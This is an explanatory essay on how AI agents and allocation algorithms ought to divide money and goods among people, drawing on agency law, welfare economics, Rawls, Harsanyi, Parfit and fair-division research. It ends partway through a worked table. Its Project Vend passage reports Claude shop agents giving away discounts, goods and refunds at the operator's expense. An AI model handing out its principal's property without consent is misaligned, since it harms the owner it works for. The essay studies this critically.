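# Should AI agents be designed to share? The ethics of how machines allocate resources among people

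## What it means for a machine to share

The ethics of allocation by AI agents is the study of how software should divide money, goods and other scarce things among the people its actions affect. It draws on moral philosophy, the law about people who act for others, and welfare economics, which compares ways of distributing resources. An agent here is software that takes actions, such as making an offer or assigning a good, without a person approving each one. Companies now let agents built on language models buy, sell and hand things out. Unless designers decide how these agents should divide what they handle, the division will depend on habits the model picked up in training.

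### A bicycle and a flat

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees a budget of $100 each and had its language model, Claude, trade their belongings for them over a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the sale of a folding bicycle that was about ten years old and needed some repair. The seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65 without either agent checking with its owner.

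Suppose a city has one subsidised flat free and forty applicants for it, and an algorithm picks the tenant. Like the bicycle agent, the algorithm decides who gets something people want, but its role is different. The bicycle agent is a representative agent, which means it acts for one principal in dealings with others. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Here it is the seller, who loses every dollar the agent concedes. The flat algorithm is an allocator, which divides a resource among several people and represents none of them against the others. The city runs the algorithm and so is loosely its principal, but the city does not want the flat for itself. An applicant would have a grievance if the algorithm was working for a rival, as would the seller if the bicycle agent was working for both sides.

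American law draws a similar line. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) sets out the common-law definition, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and owes the other a duty of loyalty. Without that duty, the relationship is not agency. The definition covers persons, so a program does not strictly meet it, and Anthropic notes that there is not yet a legal framework for AI models that transact on people's behalf. The definition is still a useful test because it raises the question of whose interests the system must not betray. The answer is clear in the case of the bicycle, but among the forty applicants there is no particular person to whom the system owes loyalty.

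Whether a company acts as its customers' agent or merely sells to them can have financial consequences. DeMott describes a suit against Priceline, an online travel company that invited customers to name a price for a hotel room. Priceline accepted a bid only when it could get the room for less, kept the difference, and did not tell customers that it worked this way. The customers argued that Priceline was their travel agent, so it owed them loyalty and should not have kept the difference without telling them. A mere seller would not have owed them that loyalty. Anyone who asks a retailer's chatbot to find the best deal is in much the same position.

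The AI industry uses the word "agent" more loosely than the law does. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define AI agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of human principals. This definition fits the bicycle agent well but the flat algorithm badly. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic states how it wants its model to behave, lists several principals: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. Their interests can conflict, as when an operator and a user want opposite things from the same sale.

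Agents may also draw on a common resource, a stock that many can use and that overuse depletes. If several farmers have irrigation agents that pump from the same aquifer, each agent represents a single farmer, as the bicycle agent represents its seller, but it has no one to bargain with. The water one agent pumps today leaves less for everyone later.

In the other arrangement, an agent manages its operator's stock. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small office shop. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. The report on the second phase, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes an attempt to fix this by adding a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds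 tripled. Customers benefited at the shop's expense. Anthropic suspects that much of this behavior came from training the models to be helpful, and that they made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

### What efficiency leaves open

In economics, an allocation is a complete statement of who gets what. If the bicycle is the only thing to change hands, the buyer ends the week with a bicycle and $35, and the seller ends it with $165. Welfare is how well a person's life or situation goes for them. A bicycle adds more to welfare if it saves a nurse an hour's walk each day than if it sits in the garage of someone who already has two. Economists represent welfare with a number called utility.

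Surplus is the total gain from a trade, which equals the most the buyer would pay minus the least the seller would accept. If the seller would have accepted $50 for the bicycle and the buyer would have paid up to $80, the surplus is $30. At the agreed price of $65, each side gains $15. At the buyer's offer of $55, the seller would have gained $5 and the buyer $25. At the asking price of $75, the seller would have gained $25 and the buyer $5.

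An allocation is Pareto efficient when nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Failing to sell the bicycle is inefficient, because a sale at any price between $50 and $80 leaves both people better off. But every one of those prices is efficient, since moving from one to another helps one side only by hurting the other. Likewise, leaving the flat empty is inefficient, but giving it to any one of the forty applicants who want it is efficient. Efficiency therefore requires the bicycle agent to close a deal and the algorithm to fill the flat, but it doesn't determine the price or the tenant. Choosing among efficient allocations requires a way to rank them, and the main candidates differ in how much weight they give to the total benefit and to the position of the worst off.

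Computer scientists faced this choice well before language models. In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011) model a society of software agents, each with a utility function that assigns a number to every bundle of goods it might hold. They give the example of an earth observation satellite that several owners have jointly paid for. Each owner's agent requests time on the instrument, and judging allocations by how well the worst-off agent does seems apt, because each owner is entitled to a fair share. For agents that trade on the internet with no commitments to one another, they think total profit is the better measure.

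They also say that choosing the standard for software agents, unlike for people, is a "technical design decision". That is true when only the software's performance is at stake, but not when the agents represent people. In their own satellite example, the owners are entitled to fair portions because they paid, not because of any fact about the programs.

### Four things that pass for sharing

Sharing here means dividing something on which several people have a claim. A claim is a reason why a particular person should have some of the good, and ignoring it wrongs that person. The satellite's owners have claims on its time, and the farmers presumably have claims on the water. In those cases, a request to "design the agent to share" is clear enough. It means the agent should leave the others their part even when it could take more. But people also use "share" for at least four other things,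 and each would require a different design.

Cooperating for mutual gain is the easiest to confuse with sharing, because both look friendly. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One yields in return for virtual currency from the other, and can spend it on a request that matters more to its user, so neither makes a sacrifice. Such an agent needs to know what its user cares about and be good at finding trades, but it need not care about the other user. Endriss and colleagues show that self-interested agents, which refuse any deal that leaves them worse off, can still reach the highest possible total utility if they can compensate one another with money and strike deals involving any number of agents and goods. If they cannot pay each other, only Pareto efficiency is guaranteed.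 Neither result ensures that the gains are even.

Giving away one's own property is a different case. One participant in Project Deal had her agent offer a colleague a free day with her dog. The generosity was hers, and the agent only carried it out. Another participant told the interviewer that he wanted colleagues to see him as nice and not as a haggler, while a third asked his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". An agent that conceded five dollars would have served the second participant but not the third. Under DeMott's account of the law, an agent must interpret its instructions as it reasonably believes the principal would now wish. The designer therefore has to give the agent a way to find out how generous the principal is. Making the agent itself generous doesn't help with this and may interfere with it.

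The shopkeeper's tungsten cube fits a third description, giving away what belongs to the principal. To the customer this looks exactly like a gift, but the difference is whether the principal consented, and the law sets a fairly high bar for consent. In DeMott's account, a principal who hires an agent does not agree to everything the agent might do. Consent to an otherwise disloyal act must cover a specific act, or a type of act that one could reasonably expect, and the agent must first disclose the material facts. For a shop agent this might mean a monthly allowance for discounts, with a record of who received them. Designing an agent to share then means something like designing it to ask the owner first, which is probably what most owners would want.

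The remaining kind of sharing is redistribution under a public rule. Taxes take from people who may have done nothing wrong and may not feel generous, and the authority of the rule and of those who made it justifies this. If the city has decided that the flat goes to the applicant in greatest need, the algorithm should apply that decision accurately and in the same way to everyone. A bicycle agent that raised its price for a rich buyer and dropped it for a poor one would also be redistributing, but it would be using the seller's money and its own guesses about people's incomes, and nobody would have voted for the policy or be able to appeal.

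These differences split the subject into three questions that people often treat as one: what makes a division good, whether the agent or some other institution (such as a court, a market rule or a tax office) should bring it about, and who may decide. Someone can think the poorer party ought to end up with more but deny that a bargaining agent is the right means, or accept the agent as the means but deny that the company that trained it may pick the rule.

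Suppose agents should accept exactly those deals that make the worst-off member of society better off. Endriss and colleagues point out that agents cannot apply this test by looking only at the parties to a deal, because identifying the worst-off person requires information about everyone's utility. The bicycle agent has information about only one buyer, so it cannot tell whether that buyer is the poorest person in the market or the richest. An allocator with forty complete applications at least has information about everyone in the pool.

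### Whether an AI may hold anything for itself

The usual assumption is that agents hold things only for people, but Project Deal produced an exception. An employee told her agent to buy itself a present for under five dollars, and it paid $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls. Anthropic says it keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf. It is hard to say what it would mean for Claude to own them.

People usually picture an AI agent as taking no cut for itself, which makes it unlike a human agent. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Principal Agent Theory* lists as one hazard of hiring someone to negotiate that the agent's preferences may differ from the principal's. Economic models of this problem are mostly about pay and incentives. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* lists their assumption that the agent works for pay as one difficulty in applying them to AI.

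Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI alignment forums, has argued that this is how things should stay. *A Sense of Fairness*, the first post in his series *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, considers an aligned AI, one that wants only what is best for humans. If society adds up everyone's wishes and includes that AI's, it counts what the humans already want a second time, and the result does not change. In practice, the AI's picture of human values will have gaps, so counting its wishes adds noise. An AI that understood this would decline a vote and defer to the people. Dearnaley also argues that our sense of fairness works for creatures with one mind per body. Software can copy itself, so if each copy received a share, an AI could enlarge its portion by running more copies.

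Later in the series, in November 2023, Dearnaley applies the argument to money. Suppose someone tips a coffee-fetching robot. An aligned robot would spend the tip on the good of humanity, most likely through a charity run by the best-informed AIs. If enough robots do this, the charity becomes an unelected second government. Until a society is ready for that, he would let AIs administer property for a human owner but not own any. He admits that people could get around this by founding a non-profit and telling an AI that works there to do good as it sees fit, and that he has no satisfactory rule against it.

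The selfless robot also has a loyalty problem, because benevolence toward everyone does not by itself give an agent a reason to serve the person who bought it. A robot that wants only what is best for humanity has no obvious reason to stay in the office fetching coffee when there are children without clean water. One of Dearnaley's remedies is to pay it a salary high enough that it does more good by staying and donating the money, but this indirectly reintroduces AI ownership. That is awkward for anyone hoping to build a representative agent out of pure benevolence.

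The argument about wishes, as a case for denying AIs a claim of their own, assumes an AI that has no wishes for itself. It shows that such an AI would not ask for anything, but not that nobody owes it anything. Schwitzgebel challenges this step in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*. He defines a person as a being with moral standing similar to a human's, for instance because it can suffer and flourish. He argues that a person should have enough self-respect to put its own interests first at times, and that it is wrong to build one that delights in servility. On this view, the robot's contentment does not justify the arrangement and may be part of what is wrong with it. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* also defends rights for AIs with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering.

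It is unclear whether any current system is like that. Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it is uncertain whether the model has some kind of consciousness or moral status. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites work challenging the idea that language models have stable preferences, and describes the evidence on AI behaviour as insufficient even for existing models. The ping-pong balls are weak evidence, because in the same experiment an agent chatted about moving into its new place, and Anthropic attributed such inventions to the model playing the part of a human online. For now, the argument about counting seems to support the usual assumption better, because it does not depend on what an AI feels. A share given to a program goes in practice to whoever controls the program and decides how many copies to run.

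If an AI did have interests that counted, both opening cases would change. The bicycle seller would have to wonder, as with a human broker, whether the agent had settled at $65 because that was a good price or because it suited the agent. The agent might also deserve some of the surplus. An allocator that divided computing time and needed some itself would have a conflict of interest. A change that helped every human but harmed the AI would no longer pass the test of efficiency, because it would make someone worse off.

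If AIs had interests, the standards for a good division would also be harder to apply. *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, a being that gets vastly more pleasure from a cookie than people do. Anyone who wants to maximise total pleasure seems bound to give it all the cookies. Equal shares raise a different problem, which the post illustrates with a monster that splits into a million individuals, claims one vote and one cookie for each, and then merges back into a single well-fed creature. Dearnaley raises a similar puzzle when he asks which of an AI's copies should own what the original owned. An allocator that recognised AIs' interests would still have to decide how many AIs to count.

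## Efficiency, equality and priority to the worst off

Suppose only people have claims, and a city's allocator has ten hours of a home helper's time to divide between Ana and Ben. Both start with zero welfare. Each hour adds three units to Ana's welfare but only one to Ben's, perhaps because his condition responds slowly to help. Every division that uses all ten hours is efficient. To choose among these divisions, the allocator needs a social welfare function, a formula that ranks allocations by combining the welfare of everyone affected.

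The units measure benefit, not hours or money, and one unit benefits Ana and Ben equally, however well off each already is. This is a strong assumption, but the philosopher Derek Parfit also makes it in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), because without it nobody can ask whether a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

### One formula for four rules

The simplest social welfare function is the utilitarian sum, which adds up everyone's welfare. An hour does three times as much for Ana as for Ben, so maximizing the sum gives her all ten hours and Ben none, for a total welfare of 30. Endriss and colleagues observe that researchers who study societies of software agents usually take the utilitarian standard for granted.

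The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's welfare instead of adding it. If Ana gets h hours, the product is 3h × (10 − h), which is largest when h is 5. Leaving Ben at zero would make the product zero, so maximizing it ensures he gets something.

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A prioritarian sum also adds across people, but it reflects this view by first converting each person's welfare into a score that rises by less with each equal gain in welfare. If the score is the square root of welfare, Ana gets 7.5 hours and Ben gets 2.5.

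Under maximin, the allocator chooses the division that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. Ana gets 2.5 hours and Ben 7.5, which puts both at 7.5 units.

All four rules come from a single instruction, which is to maximise the sum, over everyone affected, of

u^(1−α) / (1−α)

where u is a person's welfare and α is a number from zero upward. At α = 0 the expression is just u, so this is the utilitarian sum. At α = 1/2 it is twice the square root of u, which ranks allocations exactly as the square root does. At α = 1 the formula divides by zero, but it has a usable limit. Subtracting 1/(1−α) from each person's score lowers every allocation by the same amount and so leaves the ranking alone, and what remains approaches the natural logarithm of u as α approaches 1. A sum of logarithms is largest where the product is largest, so α = 1 gives the Nash product.

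An extra unit of welfare for someone at level u adds about u^(−α) to the sum. When α is 2, a unit for a person at level 1 counts a hundred times as much as a unit for a person at level 10, and when α is 10, it counts ten billion times as much. As α grows without bound, the worst-off person outweighs everyone else and the rule approaches maximin.

This also gives the best division for any α between the extremes. At that division, moving a few minutes from one person to the other brings no improvement. Those minutes produce three times as much welfare with Ana, so a unit of welfare for Ben must count three times as much as a unit for her. If a is Ana's hours and b is Ben's, then (3a/b)^α = 3, so a/b = 3^(1/α − 1).

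| α | Rule | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Utilitarian sum | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1/2 | Prioritarian sum, mild | 7.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1 | Nash product | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | Prioritarian sum, stronger | 3.7 | 6.3 | 11 | 6.3 | 17.3 |
| No upper bound | Maximin | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Ana loses three units for each unit Ben gains, so the total halves between the top row and the bottom. Mathematics alone cannot determine how large α should be. But a designer who tells a system to maximise total benefit has set α to zero, even if they never considered Ben's share.

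The figures also assume that both people start from nothing. Priority goes to people who are badly off, and they are not always hard to help. For example, if Ben already had 30 units, maximin would give all ten hours to Ana, which would be just enough for her to catch up with him.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument that an allocator should add up people's welfare in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Another economist, Abram Bergson, had recommended that people choose the form of the social welfare function by their own ethical judgement. Harsanyi thought that a few modest premises greatly narrow that choice.

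In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) reconstruct the argument from three premises. The first is that one prospect is better for a person than another if it has higher expected utility for that person, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The second is that a moral ranking of prospects also follows expected utility. The third, ex-ante Pareto, is that a prospect at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good morally, and morally better if it is also better for someone.

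A coin flip could decide whether Ana and Ben both get a visit or neither does. Alternatively, it could decide which one of them gets a visit. Each has an even chance of a visit either way, so by ex-ante Pareto the two arrangements are equally good. By the second premise, half the value of helping both plus half the value of helping neither must then equal half the value of helping only Ana plus half the value of helping only Ben. If helping neither has a value of zero, the value of helping both is the value of helping only Ana plus the value of helping only Ben. With more people and more levels of benefit, moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The argument doesn't determine the weights, because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary.

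Anyone who cares about how things turn out may prefer the first coin, because Ana and Ben always receive the same treatment under it, whereas one of them always misses out under the second. Someone who prefers it for that reason rejects ex-ante Pareto for risky prospects but might still accept it for outcomes that are certain. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list this position among the objections to the premises.

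But an allocator that doesn't maximize the sum of people's welfare can turn down a gamble that is better on average for everyone. Suppose Ana and Ben can each have 16 units of welfare for certain, or can together take an even chance of 36 units each or nothing. The gamble is worth 18 units on average to each of them. An allocator that scores each person's welfare by its square root gives the certain option a 4 and the gamble an average of 3, so it refuses the gamble. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post on how a friendly AI should combine people's preferences, warns that any alternative to the sum can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for every member of the population. The refusal is less clearly a mistake than the post suggests, since the gamble would leave both people with nothing half the time.

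Critics can also accept Harsanyi's premises but dispute what follows from them. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), his theorems were acclaimed as pathbreaking before the economist Amartya Sen criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics. The utility numbers in the theorem represent how good various gambles are for a person, and they need not match the amount of welfare in each outcome. Suppose nine units for certain are exactly as good for Ana as an even chance of 36 or nothing. On the simplest reading, her utility is then the square root of her welfare. If the same holds for Ben, adding their utilities means adding square roots of welfare, and maximising the total gives Ana 7.5 hours and Ben 2.5. A prioritarian could therefore accept all three premises. The philosopher John Broome calls doubt about the link between utility and well-being "the standard objection", and Harsanyi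 needs a further premise connecting utility with welfare to answer it.

The argument also assumes probabilities that everyone can take as given. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the theorems don't extend from this kind of risk to ordinary uncertainty. If Ana and Ben disagree about how likely a treatment is to work, an allocator may not be able to both respect their unanimous preferences beforehand and judge the results by a consistent standard.

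### Rawls and the worst-off position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls uses a thought experiment to argue for giving priority to the worst off. He holds that just institutions are those that rational people would agree to in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their social position, talents or particular interests. Rawls adds that they have no basis for estimating the probability of ending up in any given place, and that they would not risk a basic standard of living for the chance of something better. They therefore judge each set of institutions by the worst place in it. This reasoning leads to the difference principle, which requires inequalities to benefit the least advantaged.

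Harsanyi had used a similar device before Rawls, but his chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. Suppose the chooser does not know whether they will be Ana or Ben. Under the utilitarian sum, they have an even chance of getting 30 units or nothing, which averages 15, while under maximin they get 7.5 for certain. Harsanyi's chooser would take the gamble because its average is higher, but Rawls's would prefer the guaranteed 7.5.

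Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that refusing such gambles is irrational. In one example, a New Yorker is offered a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which she can take only if she flies there at once. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so under maximin she must refuse that job, however unlikely a crash is. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street. In another example, about justice between people, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi argued that, under the difference principle, the dose goes to the cancer patient because he is less fortunate.

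Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already insisted that maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and set out to defend the first without relying on the second. If he succeeded, the Chicago flight example is irrelevant. The antibiotic example is more relevant, but as Parfit notes, Rawls applied the difference principle only to the basic structure of society, alongside principles of equal liberty and equal opportunity, and to a representative member of the worst-off group instead of to individuals. Allocating a single dose of medicine or ten hours of home help falls outside that scope, so a designer who builds maximin into an allocator needs a separate argument for it.

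Rawls had a reason for giving priority to the worst off that does not involve gambling. An allocator that gives Ana everything because this produces more welfare seems to treat Ben merely as a means, which Kant forbade. Harsanyi found this argument forced. He replied that using Ben as a means would be exploiting his body or abilities for other people's sake, whereas here Ben only goes without something he had no prior right to. And if passing over Ben's small need wrongs him, passing over Ana's large need must wrong her more. This reply seriously weakens the case for absolute priority for the worst off, but it has much less force against a rule that only gives Ben's gains some extra weight.

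Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing maximin*, concludes that Rawls's arguments do not show maximin to be the only rational way to choose in the original position. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* agrees that the case for maximin is not compelling, but denies that we must therefore maximise the sum, since it is only one of many functions that morality might tell us to maximise. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the disagreement to moral ideals. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. This seems right, because the dispute is over whether it is acceptable to treat being Ana or being Ben as a coin toss, and decision theory cannot settle that.

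Ordinary opinion is somewhat closer to Rawls, at least when little is at stake. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked people which drink a manager should serve to two guests, rather than putting them behind a veil of ignorance as some experiments do. In their worked example, one drink gives the guests 15 units in total, including 4 for the less happy guest, and another gives them 13, including 5 for the less happy guest. Maximin, which favours the second drink, described participants' choices best, though maximising the sum also fitted them to a lesser extent. Participants leaned further toward the sum when the researchers told them they were players in the task. Giving up two units of the total to raise the lower score by one is a mild sacrifice, so the result does not show that people would give the antibiotic to the dying patient.

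### Levelling down and the case for priority

Maximin brings Ana and Ben level only because the allocator can move hours between them. Parfit gives the name telic egalitarians to people who believe it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. He presents the Levelling Down Objection against them. The objection is that if inequality is bad in itself, then removing it is always an improvement in one way, even when doing so hurts the better off and helps nobody. But such a change is not an improvement in any way, so inequality cannot be bad in itself.

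Suppose the allocator has split the hours equally, so that Ana has 15 units and Ben has 5, and then an accident destroys 10 of Ana's units. Ben is no better off, but the two are now equal, so a telic egalitarian must say the outcome is in one way better. In Parfit's own example, some people are blind, and the view implies that blinding everyone else would be in one way better.

Every rule in the table with a finite α ranks an allocation of 15 and 5 units above one of 5 and 5. Maximin ranks them equally, because the worst-off person has 5 units in both. Parfit finds that Rawls gave three incompatible answers to cases like this in the same book. The usual fix is leximin, which compares the worst-off people first and, if they tie, compares the next worst off. Parfit takes leximin to be Rawls's considered view, and Endriss and colleagues define the same ordering for software agents.

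Parfit offers the Priority View, his name for prioritarianism, in place of equality. He compares it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, helping Ben is more urgent because he is badly off, whether or not Ana exists.

Parfit suggests that giving priority to the worse off preserves much of what attracts people to equality. Suppose a world is divided into two equally large populations that do not know of each other. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. The first world has the higher total, yet many people prefer the second, and envy and domination can't explain why because the two halves have no contact. A prioritarian can say that the 40 units gained by the worse off count for more than the 60 lost by the better off, but this requires fairly strong priority. The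 Nash product is still higher in the unequal world, since 100 × 200 is more than 140 × 140, and the ranking reverses only at a higher α, such as 2.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin defends equality by attacking what he calls the Slogan, the claim that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for no one in any respect. Temkin thinks the Levelling Down Objection gets most of its force from the Slogan, and that the Slogan is false because it would be bad if the worst murderers fared better than the kindest saints, even if that were bad for none of them. He also draws on Ingmar Persson's argument that the Priority View is impersonal too. If Ben is worse off than Ana, prioritarians say it matters more that he receives a unit, even when it is worth no more to him than to her. If Persson is right, prioritarians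 cannot use the Slogan against egalitarians without endangering their own view.

Parfit did not rely on the Slogan, and he judged the Levelling Down Objection forceful but not decisive. Egalitarians can also concede that levelling down is always worse overall and claim only that it is better in one respect. Parfit (2012) replies that a moral theory can be right in its overall verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. An allocator might never need to settle this, because a moderate egalitarian and a prioritarian could divide Ana and Ben's hours identically. The disagreement would matter if the designer rewarded the system for narrowing a gap, since hurting the better-off group would then count as success.

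The Priority View is also incomplete, because it does not specify how much extra weight to give the worse off. Parfit says that people must simply use their judgement, so somebody has to choose an allocator's α without a theory to determine its value.

### Where the hours came from, and how much is enough

All these rules depend only on how well off people end up. Robert Nozick, who devised the utility monster, rejected this approach. As Parfit summarises his view, justice depends on how each person came by what they hold, and most goods are not available for anyone to distribute because particular people are already entitled to them. On this view, if Ana had paid for six of the ten hours herself, those six would be hers.

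Nozick's most famous case concerns the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. In the passage that Temkin quotes, each spectator freely gives Chamberlain twenty-five cents. He ends up much richer, and third parties still have what they had before, so it is hard to see who could complain of injustice. Yet the payments have changed whatever distribution existed before, and restoring it would mean undoing choices that people were entitled to make. Raising α does not answer this objection. Kasy (2024) points out in *The Political Economy of AI* that a framework that judges society by its members' welfare excludes libertarian views from the start, because those views hold that property, contract and voluntary exchange make an outcome just regardless of its effect on welfare.

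Parfit answers that a windfall does not automatically belong to whoever receives it, as when the wind blows manna into one person's lap. People may claim the manna because they had staked out the ground where it fell, but such claims have force mainly within an existing scheme of property, and the question is what that scheme should be. Nozick's view therefore seems strongest for a representative agent selling its owner's bicycle. It is weaker for hours of help that a city has bought for its residents, though a taxpayer might still question how the city got the money.

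The philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised another challenge in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), arguing that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. If six units are enough, Ana needs two hours and Ben needs six, and how the allocator uses the last two hours matters little morally. If nine units are enough, Ana needs three hours and Ben needs nine, which is more than the allocator has. Maximin would then give each of them 7.5 units, leaving both without enough. In Frankfurt's own example, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive and only forty units are available, so equal shares would kill all ten.

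The difficulty with a threshold is that an allocator trying to bring as many people as possible up to nine units will raise Ana from 8.9 to 9 before it raises Ben from 1 to 7. This seems perverse if welfare rises smoothly, but sometimes it doesn't. A dose of medicine may either work or fail, and a rent payment may or may not prevent an eviction. In such cases, the mistake is to assume that every hour of help adds the same amount of welfare, and an accurate account of how help affects welfare would serve much of the same purpose as Frankfurt's threshold.

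### Comparing Ana with Ben

So far, the allocator has known that an hour brings Ana three units and Ben one. A real system is more likely to have data on choices, ratings or bids. Kasy explains that economists usually treat choices as evidence of utility, because they assume people choose what gives them the most. This works for comparing one person's options, but not for comparing utility between people. Doubling every number on Ana's utility scale would not change any of her choices, so her choices can't show that her three units are larger than Ben's one.

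The allocator must compare the sizes of people's gains to apply the sum, and their levels to apply maximin. The Nash product requires less comparison, because doubling Ana's numbers doubles the product for every division and so does not change which division is best. For the same reason, the hours are equal at α = 1 whatever the ratio between Ana's gains and Ben's. But the Nash product does need a zero point for each person. If Ben started at 5 units instead of nothing, it would give Ana 7.5 hours.

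Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, doubt that anyone can measure welfare well enough to compare it fairly, since people differ in disposition and in how they report on themselves. They conclude that adopting any particular measure of value is a political act. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that questions of distribution require such comparisons, and that they are possible. He builds on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, which might serve as a common unit. A human assessor can at least ask Ana and Ben about their welfare, but a system that receives only clicks and payments has nothing from which to estimate that unit.

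Money is the usual substitute. If someone is indifferent between two apples and three euros, the apples are worth three euros to them, and an allocator can add up euros across people. But the amount a person will pay depends on both how much they want the thing and how little they would miss the money. Suppose an extra euro brings Ben a tenth of a unit of welfare and brings Ana, who is rich, a hundredth. Ana will pay up to €300 for an hour that gives her three units, and Ben up to €10 for an hour that gives him one. Even if an hour brought Ben twenty units, he would pay only €200 and still lose to her. Kasy calls simply adding up euros "very anti-egalitarian", because it treats a euro for a billionaire the same as a euro for someone who is starving.

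An allocator that treats those bids as measures of welfare will calculate that Ana gains thirty times as much per hour as Ben, when she actually gains three times as much. At α = 1/2 it will give her about 9.7 of the ten hours. Under maximin, the same mistake works against her. Because she appears to need very little time to match Ben's welfare, the allocator gives her about 20 minutes, which leaves her with less than one unit of welfare while Ben has nearly ten. People who understood the rule would have reason to exaggerate their gains in the first case and to play them down in the second.

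Kasy suggests working backwards from the decisions a society actually makes to the weights on different people that would justify them. An auditor who knew that each hour brings Ana three units of welfare and Ben one, and who saw the allocator give them 7.5 and 2.5 hours, could work out that α was 1/2. An auditor who didn't know how much each person gains could not tell this allocator from one that follows maximin and wrongly estimates that Ben gains three times as much per hour as Ana. To check the rule, the auditor would need the allocator's welfare estimates as well as its decisions.

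## Fair shares, claims and lotteries for things that cannot be divided

An allocator can split ten hours of home help in almost any proportion, but a kidney, a flat or a place on a course can go to only one person. If forty equally badly housed applicants would gain equally from the one free flat, the forty possible choices rank equally under every value of α, and thirty-nine people get nothing whoever the city chooses. Welfare totals also require comparing one person's gains with another's. Researchers on fair division avoid that comparison by asking how each person values the shares on offer, while some philosophers start from the claims people have to the good being allocated.

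### Four tests for a division

An allocation is envy-free when nobody prefers another person's share to their own. It is proportional when each of n people values their own share at at least 1/n of what everything is worth to them. Both tests use only a person's own valuations, so doubling all of one person's numbers changes nothing. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, an envy-free allocation that hands out everything is also proportional, because a share at least as good as every other share is at least as good as the average. Values do not always add up this way. *Fairness* (Endriss, 2024) gives the example of a left shoe and a right shoe, each worth nothing alone and 50 as a pair.

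Two people can always divide a cake in a way that passes both tests. One cuts it into two pieces she values equally, and the other chooses. But if two people want the same flat, giving it to either of them fails both tests, because the other gets nothing and envies the winner.

Researchers have therefore looked for weaker tests. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if any person's envy of another would disappear if we ignored one item in the other's share. Letting people take turns picking items always passes this test. Suppose Ben picks after Ana. If we ignore her first pick, Ben chose each of his items just before she chose her next one, so he could have taken hers instead. He therefore likes his own share at least as much as the rest of hers. Hosseini, in *Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution of Resources and Tasks*, notes that there is always an allocation of goods that passes this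 test and is also Pareto efficient, although taking turns does not always find one.

The maximin share is a minimum for each person. Suppose Ana sorts the items into as many bundles as there are people, knowing that she will receive the bundle she likes least. Her maximin share is the highest value she can guarantee herself this way. With two people, cutting and choosing always gives both at least their maximin share. With more people, it is sometimes impossible to give everyone theirs, though Hosseini reports a proof that there is always an allocation that gives two-thirds of the people their full maximin share.

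### Three items and two people

Suppose person 1 values items A, B and C at 8, 7 and 5, and person 2 values them at 5, 3 and 2. There are eight ways to hand out the items.

| Person 2 gets | Person 1's value | Person 2's value | Total | Envy-free | Envy-free up to one good | Pareto efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 | No | No | Yes |
| C | 15 | 2 | 17 | No | No | Yes |
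| B | 13 | 3 | 16 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A | 12 | 5 | 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | 8 | 5 | 13 | No | Yes | No |
| A and C | 7 | 7 | 14 | No | Yes | Yes |
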